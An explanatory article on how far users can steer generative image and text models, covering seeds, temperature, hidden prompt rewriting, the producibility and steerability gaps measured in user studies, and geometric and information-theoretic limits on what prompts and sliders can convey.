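# Human control of generative models: the gap between what users can specify and what a generator can express

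## What does a user control when a generative model produces something?

Generative models are computer programs that learn from a large stock of examples and then produce new items of the same kind, such as pictures, prose, music or video. The trained model, or generator, takes random noise, a written request (a prompt) or both as input and turns it into an output. Human control of generative models is the study of how closely a person can get that output to match what they want. It draws on machine learning, information theory, control theory and human-computer interaction, and it starts from the fact that a generator can make far more different things than any one user can ask for.

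In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) illustrate the mismatch with an imagined user, Alice, who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. She writes a description and revises it over several rounds until the picture is reasonably close, but then gets stuck because she cannot put into words what is still wrong. Yet if she were shown two new versions, she could probably tell which was closer to the street she remembers.

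Alice is steering, which means trying, in one step or several, to get a generator to produce an output that meets her goal. Her handle is the part of the generator's input she can set, in this case a text box. Engineers call a process "human-in-the-loop" when a person's judgement feeds back into it as it runs, as Alice's does each time she looks at the picture and retypes. How much her handle changes the picture depends on what else determines it.

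### How an input becomes an output

The simplest case is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. During training, one network, the generator, makes images while a second learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves against the other. After training, the generator alone turns a latent vector, which is a list of numbers, into an image. Each point in the latent space, the space of all such vectors, corresponds to an image.

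*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a face generator whose latent vector has 512 numbers. A small network converts this vector into a second one of the same length. Eighteen layers then build the face from a 4×4 grid to 1024×1024 pixels, and the second vector sets how strongly each visual feature appears at every layer. Copying the settings of the coarsest layers from one face to another transferred pose, face shape and eyeglasses, while copying those of the finest layers transferred mainly the colour scheme. None of the 512 numbers is labelled "glasses" or anything similar, and a single direction in a latent space may change hairstyle and skin tone together. StyleGAN also adds fresh random noise at each layer. Across 100 noise draws for the same latent vector, individual hairs moved but identity and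 pose stayed the same.

Most image generators that take a prompt are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε in known proportions:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so the last x_t is almost pure noise. The network takes x_t as input and predicts ε. Substituting this prediction into the equation and solving for x₀ gives an estimate of the clean image. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards it and repeats, typically for 30 to 50 steps.

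The model takes the prompt as input along with the noise. A text encoder, often one trained on captioned images, converts the prompt into an array of numbers called a prompt embedding. At every step, the denoising network compares regions of the partly formed image with parts of the embedding and adjusts its prediction accordingly. Many diffusion models do all this in a latent space, where the image is compressed, and expand it to pixels at the end. Rajagopalan and colleagues say this space has about 16,000 dimensions in the kind of model they use.

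A language model instead generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token that could come next, uses those scores to draw one at random, appends it and repeats. Some image generators do the same with tokens that stand for patches of a picture. Janus-Pro, for example, builds a small image from 576 such tokens. Chance therefore affects every token, and each draw changes the scores for all later ones.

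Temperature sets how much chance. If the candidate tokens have scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of drawing token i at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the odds favour the higher-scoring one by about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of T = 1, 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5, and 1.6 to 1 at T = 2. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

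The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, and so the same starting noise in a diffusion model or the same random draws in a language model.

### Who sets each input

The generator may receive a different prompt from the one the user wrote. In the image tool that OpenAI offers to software developers, a chat model automatically revises the prompt before the image model gets it. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming. The developer can read the revised prompt in the tool's reply and decides whether to show it to the person using the finished app.

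Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows an 18-word request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh, expanded to roughly 130 words. The rewriter added a tuxedo, a white shirt, a bow tie and a dramatic shadow. It wrote a different text for the second image of the same request, so the two results differ partly because of their wording, not only because of image noise. Rewriting is on by default. Callers can turn it off, though Google says this may reduce image quality. The service returns the rewritten text only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so a user who writes a longer, more exact description cannot check how it was changed.

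The user also controls the product's settings. OpenAI's tool lets the caller choose image size, quality, file format, compression and background, and whether to make a new image or edit an old one. Several of these have an "auto" option that leaves the choice to the model. These settings give the caller some control, but none of them would make Alice's picture look more like her street.

The list contains no seed, which matters for Alice. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested the seed's effect by generating images for 22,512 prompts with the same 1,024 seeds in two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the one-step SDXL Turbo, for a total of about 46 million images. Certain seeds gave greyscale images whatever the prompt, and others kept adding borders or a broad band of white sky. With the same seed, changing only an adjective in the prompt left the main object at much the same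 place, size and depth in the frame. A classifier identified the seed behind an image more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Swapping seeds partway through generation made no visible difference, which suggests that nearly all of the seed's effect comes from the starting noise. That test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sampling method it used (DDIM) adds no fresh noise during generation in its usual setting.

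So a number Alice never saw may determine where the houses stand on her street and how much sky is above them. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises users to describe subject, composition, style and constraints, then refine one thing at a time. This is sensible when Alice edits an existing picture, but if she generates from scratch with a new seed each time, the noise changes along with the wording, and she cannot tell which moved the houses.

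The seed's influence varies a good deal between models. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found "surprisingly little visual variation" when they sampled repeatedly from one prompt, and SDXL Turbo was one of their two examples. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) reports the same lack of variation for fast models that generate in a few steps. These findings are compatible with a classifier identifying SDXL Turbo's seeds almost perfectly, since a classifier can pick up traces too slight to matter to a person. For Alice, so little variation would mean that pressing "generate" again returns nearly the same wrong street.

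A user who repeats a prompt with the same seed may still not get the same image. Servers save time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the batch's size and shape change the order in which the graphics processor adds up numbers. Rounding then makes the sums slightly different, and the differences can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) held prompt and seed constant and compared images made alone with images made in a batch, across six models. For Emu3.5, which builds images token by token, none of 100 batched images matched the version made alone, and average structural similarity was about 0.6, where 1 means identical. With SDXL, a diffusion model, every image changed, but only slightly. HiDream-O1's images did not change in two of its three number formats. Repeating the same batch gave identical images, so the differences came from batching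 and not from randomness. Most of the altered images were as good as the originals, with exceptions such as scoreboards and other images containing digits. Conde and colleagues point out that batching could also affect edits, so that a part of the picture the user asked to keep might change. Language models have the same problem, even with greedy decoding.

Users of text generators could once expect to control temperature, which adjusts how random the output is. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the generic controls, useful for seeing a wide range of outputs early in a project and a narrow one later. The paper cites a study of a music tool in which novices dragged the temperature sliders to both extremes to find out what the system could do. Some providers have since removed this control and now set the amount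 of randomness themselves. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and the related sampling settings. According to a table users compiled in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally don't accept these settings either.

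### The size of the mismatch

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) gave people one to ten sliders for adjusting faces from StyleGAN2, the redesign of StyleGAN described in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019). Each slider moved the latent vector along one of the directions in which the vectors vary most. In a latent space with 512 dimensions, like the original StyleGAN's, ten sliders control the vector's position along ten directions, and the random starting face determines its position along the other 502.

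Alice's case is more lopsided. If her prompt has twenty words and the starting noise has 16,000 dimensions, there are 800 random numbers for every word she typed. The prompt embedding is also a large array, but its size gives her no more control, because the encoder computes it from her words alone. Two streets that she would describe in the same words get the same embedding.

These ratios overstate the loss, since much of the noise determines details that nobody minds leaving to chance, like the hairs in StyleGAN's portraits. Alice does not care about the exact grain of the asphalt, but the same noise also determines the slope of a roof, which she may care about very much.

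### Three explanations for a street that stays wrong

Rajagopalan and colleagues give three reasons why prompting stalls, and *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives much the same list from the perspective of human-computer interaction.

A text prompt may carry too little information to specify the image Alice wants. Images vary in many more ways than sentences do, so any prompt of practical length fits a great many streets, and hers is only one of them. If this is the problem, better phrasing will help her little, and she needs another kind of input, such as a sketch or an old photograph. However, Chen and colleagues warn that too much control overwhelms people, while too little leaves them unable to steer the output.

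Or Alice may be unable to describe what she wants. She would recognise the street at once, but she has no word for the way the kerb dips at the corner, and parts of her mental picture may be vague until she sees a version that is wrong. Chen and colleagues stress that people do not always have clear intentions that they could express in any form. Letting her specify more detail would not solve this, but asking her only to choose among pictures might. Rajagopalan and colleagues built their system, MultiBO, on that idea.

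A model may also fail to follow a clear request. Alice asks for "three houses, the one on the left with a green door" and gets four houses. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that models place objects correctly and produce the right number of them significantly more often with some random seeds than with others, so the same request can succeed or fail by luck. In that case, neither more expressive controls nor a better-worded prompt would fix the problem.

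All three look the same to her, because in each case the picture is close and she cannot get it any closer. They can also occur together. The street may also lie outside the producible set, meaning that this generator could not make it from any input. An experimenter can rule that out by choosing a target image that the generator has already made and asking people to reproduce it.

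## Can people steer a model to an output it is known to be able to produce?

Alice's picture may stay wrong because the model can't produce her street, or because she never found the right input. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) expressed this distinction as an equation. They then had people try to recreate pictures the model had already made, to see how far users fall short when the model is known to be able to produce the target.

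### Two gaps

Let X be the set of all conceivable outputs, say all possible images, and let S be the producible set of a model m. The user's goal enters as a reward function r, which gives every output in X a number, higher for outputs that serve the goal better. The highest reward of any output in X is r*_X, and the highest reward of any output in S is r*_S. Finally, h(m, r) is the output that a person with goal r ends up with after using model m, so r(h(m, r)) is the reward that person gets. The total shortfall then splits in two:

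r*_X − r(h(m, r)) = [r*_X − r*_S] + [r*_S − r(h(m, r))]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, the loss that occurs because the generator cannot make the best conceivable output for the goal. The second is the steerability gap, the further loss when the user does not get the best output the generator can make.

Suppose Alice would give 10 points to a perfect picture of her street. The best picture this generator could make would get 9, perhaps because it always garbles the name on the shop sign, and the picture she ends up with gets 4. Of her 6-point shortfall, 1 point is the producibility gap and 5 are the steerability gap. If a new version of the generator can spell the shop sign but Alice steers it no better than the old one, she still ends up with a 4, so the producibility gap shrinks to 0 and the steerability gap grows to 6.

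The equation always holds because it only subtracts r*_S and adds it back. Neither gap can be negative, since everything in S is also in X and whatever Alice gets is in S. The equation is useful because it draws attention to r*_S, which the usual tests leave out. Two standard measures of image models, Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance, rate the images a model makes but not whether users can get the ones they want. Tests with real users measure the reward people end up with, which reflects both gaps without separating them.

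A small steerability gap does not by itself make a model useful. A model that made the same picture for every prompt would have no steerability gap, because every user would get the best output it can make, but it would be useless to nearly everyone. A model might also be able to make every picture anyone could want, and its users could still end up with terrible ones if they cannot steer it.

### A goal that is certainly within range

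To measure the steerability gap directly, an experimenter would need to know the user's reward function, which exists only in the user's head. The experimenter would also have to search everything the model can make for the best output. Vafa and colleagues get around both problems by supplying the goal themselves. They draw an image x_g from the model, show it to a person, and ask that person to use the same model to make an image as close to it as possible. The reward for an image x is minus its distance from the goal, as other people judge it:

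r(x) = −d(x_g, x)

The distance from an image to itself is 0, so x_g scores 0, and no image can score higher. The model made x_g, so x_g belongs to S, and both r*_S and r*_X equal 0. The producibility gap is therefore 0, and the steerability gap is d(x_g, h(m, r)), the distance between the goal image and the person's copy.

The main study covered ten text-to-image models: DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, two versions of Flux, Ideogram v2 Turbo and Photon Flash. To make each goal image, the researchers gave the model a random caption from PixelProse, a large collection of detailed image descriptions. A participant then had five prompts to reproduce the image, and saw each result before writing the next. In all, 277 people from the survey platform Prolific worked on 554 goal images and made 2,770 attempts.

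A separate group supplied 18,550 ratings. Some rated, on a four-point scale, how satisfied they would be with a copy if they had been trying to get the goal image. Others rated the similarity of the copy and the goal out of 10, or judged whether the fifth copy was closer to the goal than the first. A last group read a prompt and decided whether it better described the goal or the image it had produced.

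These details and the figures that follow come from the March 2025 preprint. Vafa and colleagues published the final version at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and again conclude in the abstract that all the models perform poorly on steerability.

### How close the copies came

The raters found 60% of the copies unsatisfactory. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with only 10%. Photon Flash had the highest similarity ratings and DALL-E 2 the lowest. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

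Practice helped only modestly. In 62% of cases, the fifth copy was closer to the goal than the first, compared with the 50% expected if four more attempts made no difference. The rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash. In a later part of the study, new participants prompted the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in 55% of cases the last image was closer than the first, as measured by an automatic similarity score. For abstract tile patterns, which are harder to describe, the rate was 56%.

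*The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), a thesis on the same work, concludes that steering "doesn't reliably improve with more attempts". People tend to get a little closer to the target, but any one person has a good chance of ending up further away. On DreamSim, a neural network's similarity score meant to mirror human judgement, the average for copies from the eight models other than the DALL-Es rose from 0.639 at the first attempt to 0.695 at the fifth. That rise is about five times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

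The ratings of the prompts may help explain why the copies fell short. The first prompt described the goal better than it described its own result 54% of the time, and the fifth did so 62% of the time. Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that models fail to produce what people's words describe, even when they are capable of it.

The 54% is weak evidence for that. Suppose someone types "a red barn in the snow" and the goal and the copy are two different red barns in the snow. The model has followed the prompt, but raters have no reason to match the prompt with one barn over the other, so they will split about evenly. If the prompts were accurate but left a lot out, we would expect roughly this result, a figure just above 50%.

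The 62% is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the model left out something the later prompts contained. People likely used their later attempts to ask again for whatever was missing. The figure was 72% for DALL-E 2, 70% for Ideogram, and 52% for both DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 Large. Each of these has a standard error of five or six points, so the ranking is rough, but the models do seem to differ in how much they contribute to the failures. With DALL-E 3, the bigger problem was probably that the prompts left things out.

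### Learning or more tries

A person's best copy out of five scored 23% higher on DreamSim than their first. Some of this gain would appear even if people changed their prompts at random, because the best of five draws usually beats the first. To find out how much, Vafa and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o, the first prompt from each of 100 participants and asked it to write more detailed variations. They didn't give it the goal image or the image that the first prompt had produced. They then made an image from each variation and kept whichever came closest to the goal.

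With four rewrites, the same number a participant had, this blind procedure achieved 52% of the human improvement. With twenty, it achieved 87%.

Luck may not account for half of what people gained, because GPT-4o had instructions to add detail, and detail may help in its own right when the goals come from detailed captions. But every new image also started from new random noise, so some of the blind gain would have appeared if the researchers had run the first prompt four more times. The preprint does not include that comparison, which would have separated the effect of new wording from that of new noise.

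The procedure was also less blind than its name suggests, because the score used to pick the best image depended on the goal, even though GPT-4o had no access to it. In practice, someone who knows the goal would have to pick the best image. The same paper tests an alternative based on this principle, in which people steer by choosing images.

### The seed that nobody gave them

Participants did not know which seed had produced the goal image, so even if one of them had typed the original caption word for word, the model would have started from different noise and made a different picture. The preprint does not report a score for how close such a picture would come to the goal. This is the most important missing number, because it would show the best result a participant could expect from prompting alone. If raters were also dissatisfied with many of those pictures, much of the 60% dissatisfaction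 would not be due to how well people write prompts.

The test is still a fair measure of the steerability gap, because the model can make the goal image and the user cannot get it. But part of the loss would come from an input that the user cannot control.

Giving people control of the seed did not help. In another survey, on the eight models that accept a seed, participants could choose one with each prompt, so they could reuse a seed that seemed to give the right style or layout. Their copies averaged 0.674 on DreamSim, compared with 0.672 for people without the option. This is not very surprising, since they had only five attempts, there were about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and they did not know which seed had produced the goal image.

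Giving people the right seed helped. Vafa and colleagues restricted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three seeds. In the one-seed version, every attempt started from the same noise as the goal image. Participants' copies were closer to the goal image when there were fewer seeds. Since the seed largely determines the layout, as *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* found, participants in the one-seed version got much of the layout right without having to describe it. Players of an earlier game, *ArtWhisperer* (2023), also had a fixed seed when they tried to match a target image using Stable Diffusion 2.1.

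The restricted versions could make fewer images, and Vafa and colleagues tried to measure this loss too. They took 50 images from models outside the Stable Diffusion family and looked for the closest match each version could make, trying up to 30 combinations of reworded prompt and seed. The versions with fewer seeds produced worse matches. Part of this difference may be an artefact of the search, because a version with one seed offers fewer combinations to try, and with fewer tries the best match is usually worse.

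The trade-off does not always hold. DALL-E 3 is more capable than DALL-E 2, and people steered it no worse. Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful with the ranking of the ten models. Each model supplied its own goal images, so participants using different models copied different images. If a model's images hardly vary from seed to seed, as Harrington and colleagues found with SDXL Turbo, its users get some of the advantage of the one-seed version, and the model could seem easy to steer merely because its range is narrow.

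### Copying a headline

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on five language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemini. They took real news headlines and had a model rewrite each in a particular style and tone. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts at writing instructions that would turn the original into the rewritten one. Their instructions could include words from the original but not words that appeared only in the rewritten headline, since otherwise participants could have told the model to repeat it.

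Sixty-two people worked on 118 headlines, and another 70 gave 2,030 ratings. The raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the results. The fifth headline was closer to the goal than the first only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. Claude had the highest rate, at 59%, and GPT-4o the lowest, at 40%, but there were too few headlines per model for these differences to mean much.

In one example of the task, a participant tried to get the model to turn a headline about what James Gandolfini's son had learned the night before into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for the style of a sceptical scientific article, and the model produced a headline containing "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". The participant could not type the word "Sopranos", so the next instructions asked for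 a hint of the artist's high-pitched voice. The model responded with "High Notes of Heredity", and by the fifth attempt it had produced "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", which shares fewer words with the goal than the first attempt did.

A person who really wanted that headline would have typed "Sopranos", so the ban on words surely caused some of the poor results. The ban was still necessary because text, unlike a picture, can be put whole into a text prompt, and a user who already had the exact words would have nothing left to steer. The headline test is therefore best read as evidence about users who know the tone or style they want but do not yet have the words.

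### An earlier experiment on adapting to a new model

An experiment from December 2023 suggests that people learn something about the model they are using, even though half of their improvement can come from blind rewriting. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) asked people to reproduce one of 15 stock images, such as business graphics and architectural photographs. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses. Each of the 1,893 people in the final sample submitted at least ten prompts within 25 minutes. Participants earned $4, plus another $8 if their best image was in the top fifth.

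Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups and did not know which model they were using. The first group used DALL-E 2. The second used DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged. The third used DALL-E 3 with its default setup, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt, without the participants' knowledge, before the image model received it.

The researchers ran every prompt ten times and averaged the ten images' similarity to the target, which removes most of the effect of the random seed. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that maps images and text into a common space, and a second similarity measure, DreamSim, gave consistent results. The targets were stock images that neither model was known to be able to produce, so the scores reflect both the producibility gap and the steerability gap.

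People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words added content. They were also more likely to build on their previous prompt instead of starting over.

Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model to find out how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the prompts. The table gives the scores relative to those of DALL-E 2 prompts run on DALL-E 2.

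| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

The better model, with the prompts held constant, accounts for 51% of the total gain (top row). The better prompts, with the model held constant, account for nearly all the rest (right-hand column). The DALL-E 3 users' prompts brought no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so their advantage depended on a model that could use the detail.

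People adjust to the model they are given within 25 minutes. But their adapted prompts account for less than a tenth of a standard deviation of the gain, and the evidence for this contribution (p = 0.024) is much weaker than the evidence for the effect of the model. Weaker performers gained more from the model upgrade than stronger ones did, but the benefit of adapting prompts did not differ significantly with skill.

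Jahani and colleagues also offer a small theory of why people put more into their prompts when the model improves. They write the quality of the result as

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity to turn prompts into faithful images, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts in. If each unit of effort costs k, the user does best by maximizing Q − kx, which gives

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

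Under the paper's formula, a better model encourages more effort (x* rises with θ) only while θs is less than e (about 2.7) times k, that is, while effort is burdensome compared with what it achieves. The paper states the relationship without this condition. Above that threshold, a better model lowers the best level of effort. With s = 1 and k = 0.01, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 lowers it from 7.8 to 4.6, because the better model gets close to perfect quality with less work. The longer prompts are a solid experimental finding, but the theory explains them only if θs is below the threshold, which nobody has checked.

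### What hidden rewriting did

The group whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored only 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 users, so the rewriting removed 58% of the advantage of having DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The true loss may be larger, because the hidden instruction in the comparison group reduced the rewriting but didn't stop it completely.

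In the blind rewriting experiment, GPT-4o also added detail without knowing the goal, but the images came closer to it. The results differ because the studies scored them differently. Vafa and colleagues kept the best of several rewrites and counted the gain as zero if none beat the original, so bad rewrites could not lower the score. Jahani and colleagues averaged over everything users got. Rewriting a prompt without knowing the goal changes the image in an arbitrary direction, which helps if someone can pick the best of several results but hurts if the user has to accept whatever image results.

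Hidden rewriting like this is still common, including at OpenAI and Google. It harms people like Alice, who have a particular picture in mind and choose their words to match it, but the experiment does not show that it is bad for everyone. Someone who types four words and wants an attractive image may well prefer the embellished version. Some newer rewriters, such as *VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), check the generated image before revising the prompt. This could catch a missing object that the prompt mentions, but it could not detect that Alice's street had the wrong slope if her prompt never mentioned one.

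### Outputs that no prompt reaches

Every goal image in the benchmark was generated from a caption, so at least one prompt leads to it, given the right seed. The benchmark never tests images that a generator may be able to make but that no prompt can produce. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) gives a reason to think such images exist. When the quality of a model's training data falls, prompts quickly become unable to produce a given concept, but intervening in the model's latent space at the right stage of the computation often still produced it.

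In such cases, the sizes of the two gaps depend on how S is defined. Suppose that no prompt could get Alice a picture worth more than 7, but an engineer who altered the latent vectors could get her one worth 9. If S contains only what prompts and seeds can produce, her producibility and steerability gaps are both 3. If S also includes what the engineer can produce, the gaps are 1 and 5, as before. Her total shortfall is 6 either way. Anyone comparing two generators has to define S the same way for both, or the comparison will be meaningless.

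The problem is sharper for language models. The temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all its tokens could in principle write any text. If S includes every such text, the producibility gap is zero for every goal, and the steerability gap accounts for the whole shortfall, even when the model simply writes poorly. The equation is useful only if S is limited to texts that the model produces with some reasonable probability, and any such limit is somewhat arbitrary. The headline test avoids this difficulty by using texts that the model did produce.

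Researchers can steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves, under assumptions about how models work in practice, that this almost always puts the model into a state that no prompt could produce. A prompt might still produce the same text, since different internal states can lead to the same words. Even so, success with this kind of steering is poor evidence that an ordinary user could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

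### Copying and wanting

Outside experiments, people rarely need an exact copy of anything. Vafa and colleagues give the example of someone who wants clip art for a scientific presentation. Thousands of pictures would do, and it wouldn't matter if the clouds or the colour of a lab coat came out differently. In the copying task, however, every visible difference from the goal can count against the user. In this respect, the benchmark probably exaggerates how badly people do in everyday use.

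In other ways the task is easier than real use. The participants could see the goal image on the screen, so they did not have to work out what they wanted or remember it, and they could check each copy against the original feature by feature. Alice has only her memory of the street, and the generator may not be able to produce it. She is also the only person who can judge the result, whereas the benchmark relied on outside raters, who had to imagine wanting the goal image.

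These differences have opposite effects, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger. The 60% is best understood as a result about one demanding task, not as an estimate of how often users are disappointed. People with a clear goal and a capable model often fail to close the gap between the output and their goal by rewording the prompt. This finding carries over most easily to other situations because it depends least on how strict the raters were.

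Real users also have options that the participants lacked. In the usual process described in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts* (2025), people refine a prompt until they get what they want or give up. The participants had exactly five attempts, and each attempt produced a new picture from scratch, so someone who got the barn right but the sky wrong risked losing the barn when trying to fix the sky. Tools that can edit an existing picture may let users keep the part that is right.

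All the models in both studies came out before March 2025, and several are much older, so it would be a mistake to apply the percentages to the generators of late 2026. If newer models follow detailed prompts more faithfully, a smaller share of prompts should fit the goal better than the images they produce, and later attempts should help more often. But better prompt-following would not reduce the loss caused by the seed, which OpenAI's tool still does not let users set. A new round of the benchmark could easily measure that loss by running each goal's original caption again with fresh seeds and asking raters how satisfied they would be with those pictures.

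## How much of an intention can a prompt or a few sliders carry?

In the copying experiments, models sometimes left out things that people had asked for. But even a model that followed every word would often make the wrong picture, because the same words usually fit many pictures. Part of the shortfall therefore depends on how much a prompt or a set of sliders can convey. Geometry limits what a few sliders can reach, and information theory limits how much any message, including a prompt, can convey.

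### What a few sliders can reach

Suppose Alice has one slider, and everything else, including the seed, stays fixed. As she drags it, the picture moves along a single curve through the space of possible pictures. With two sliders, she can reach any picture on a surface. In general, if the output changes smoothly with d sliders, the reachable set (all the outputs that permitted inputs can produce from a given starting point) has at most d dimensions, no matter how varied the pictures the generator can produce.

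The ten sliders in GANSlider gave people a ten-dimensional slice of the latent space. If that space has 512 dimensions, the slice takes up none of its volume, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness would take up no room in a box, so a target drawn at random from that space would almost certainly lie outside the slice.

This matters because the slice may contain no point close to the target. If latent vectors varied equally in all 512 directions, the best setting of ten sliders would on average remove only 10/512, or 2%, of the squared distance from the starting face to a random target. GANSlider's sliders should do better because they follow the directions in which the vectors vary most.

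*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proved a version of the dimension limit for neural networks. The outputs of a network built from standard layers lie in a countable collection of curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional counterparts, none of which has more dimensions than the input. This needed a proof because continuity alone does not guarantee the limit. A Peano curve is continuous and passes through every point of a square, even though a single number gives the position along it.

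A network of this kind can approximate a Peano curve but cannot trace one exactly. *High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks* (Perekrestenko, Eberhard and Bölcskei, 2021) shows that a deep enough network can turn one random number into an arbitrarily close approximation of any bounded distribution, in any number of dimensions. The construction uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, making one tooth. Feeding the output back into the function doubles the number of teeth. After ten applications there are 512 teeth, and the graph passes within a thousandth of every point in a square with sides of length 1.

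A slider that worked like this would be almost useless, because moving it by a thousandth of its length would take the picture from one extreme to the other. Alice could reach nearly any picture in principle, but she would have to set the slider to many decimal places and know which decimals to choose. If she can set it to only 100 distinguishable positions, she can choose among only 100 pictures, whatever the shape of the curve. A user's control therefore depends on the number of dimensions and on how many different settings the user can make, which is the kind of quantity information theory measures.

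### Why the output cannot reveal more than the prompt

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and K equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ K bits, so eight possible streets amount to 3 bits. If the possibilities have unequal probabilities p(w), the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here W is the user's intention. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

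I(W; P) = H(W) − H(W | P)

H(W | P) is the uncertainty about the intention W that remains after reading the prompt P. If Alice's prompt narrows eight equally likely streets to two, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the prompt carries 2 bits.

A user's intention W determines the prompt P, and the model turns the prompt into an output Y, which gives the chain W → P → Y. *A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as a chain of this kind and defines its aim as maximizing the mutual information between the chain's two ends. The chain assumes that the intention affects the output only through the prompt. The output may also depend on random noise that is independent of the intention.

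We can now write the information that the prompt and the output jointly give about the intention in two ways:

I(W; P, Y) = I(W; P) + I(W; Y | P) = I(W; Y) + I(W; P | Y)

The term I(W; Y | P) is zero, because the output adds nothing about the intention for someone who has already read the prompt. The term I(W; P | Y) can't be negative. It follows that

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; P)

The data processing inequality implies that a picture generated only from Alice's prompt can't contain more information about her intention than the prompt does. If the prompt fits two streets equally well, the picture may happen to show the right one, but the model would have been just as likely to make that picture if she had meant the other.

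*Intent Signal Theory* (2026) applies the inequality to language models. In a schematic example, a user has five requirements, but the prompt omits four of them, including a business audience and a tone suited to a company board. The model's answer looks complete but has generic defaults in their place. The paper concludes that no improvement to the model can fix such failures.

That is true only if the missing requirements are unrelated to what the user wrote. For example, a request about procurement software makes a business audience likely, and a better model may use that information when a weaker one does not. The inequality limits how much any model can recover from a prompt, but a given model may recover much less.

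The chain also fails if an assistant remembers earlier conversations, because it then has another source of information about the user. The inequality holds again if P includes everything the system has received from or about that user. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) uses the same three-part chain but warns that researchers still have to confirm that the output depends only on the prompt, and it measures none of the information quantities.

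### What precision costs

How many bits does an intention take? Rate–distortion theory gives the minimum for a given level of accuracy. Suppose an intention consists of d independent features, each with a normal distribution of variance σ², and the system must estimate each one with a mean squared error of at most D. The message then needs at least

R = (d/2) log₂(σ²/D) bits

Halving the typical error for d features means cutting the error variance to a quarter, which requires (d/2) log₂ 4 = d bits. That is 10 bits for ten features and 512 bits for 512 features. Cutting the typical error to a tenth requires about 3.3 bits per feature, or 33 bits for ten features and 1,701 bits for 512.

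Real messages need more bits than this minimum, which only elaborate schemes that encode many features together can approach. If Alice stated only whether each feature was above or below average, she would use one bit per feature and reduce the error variance to 36% of its original value, compared with the theoretical limit of 25%.

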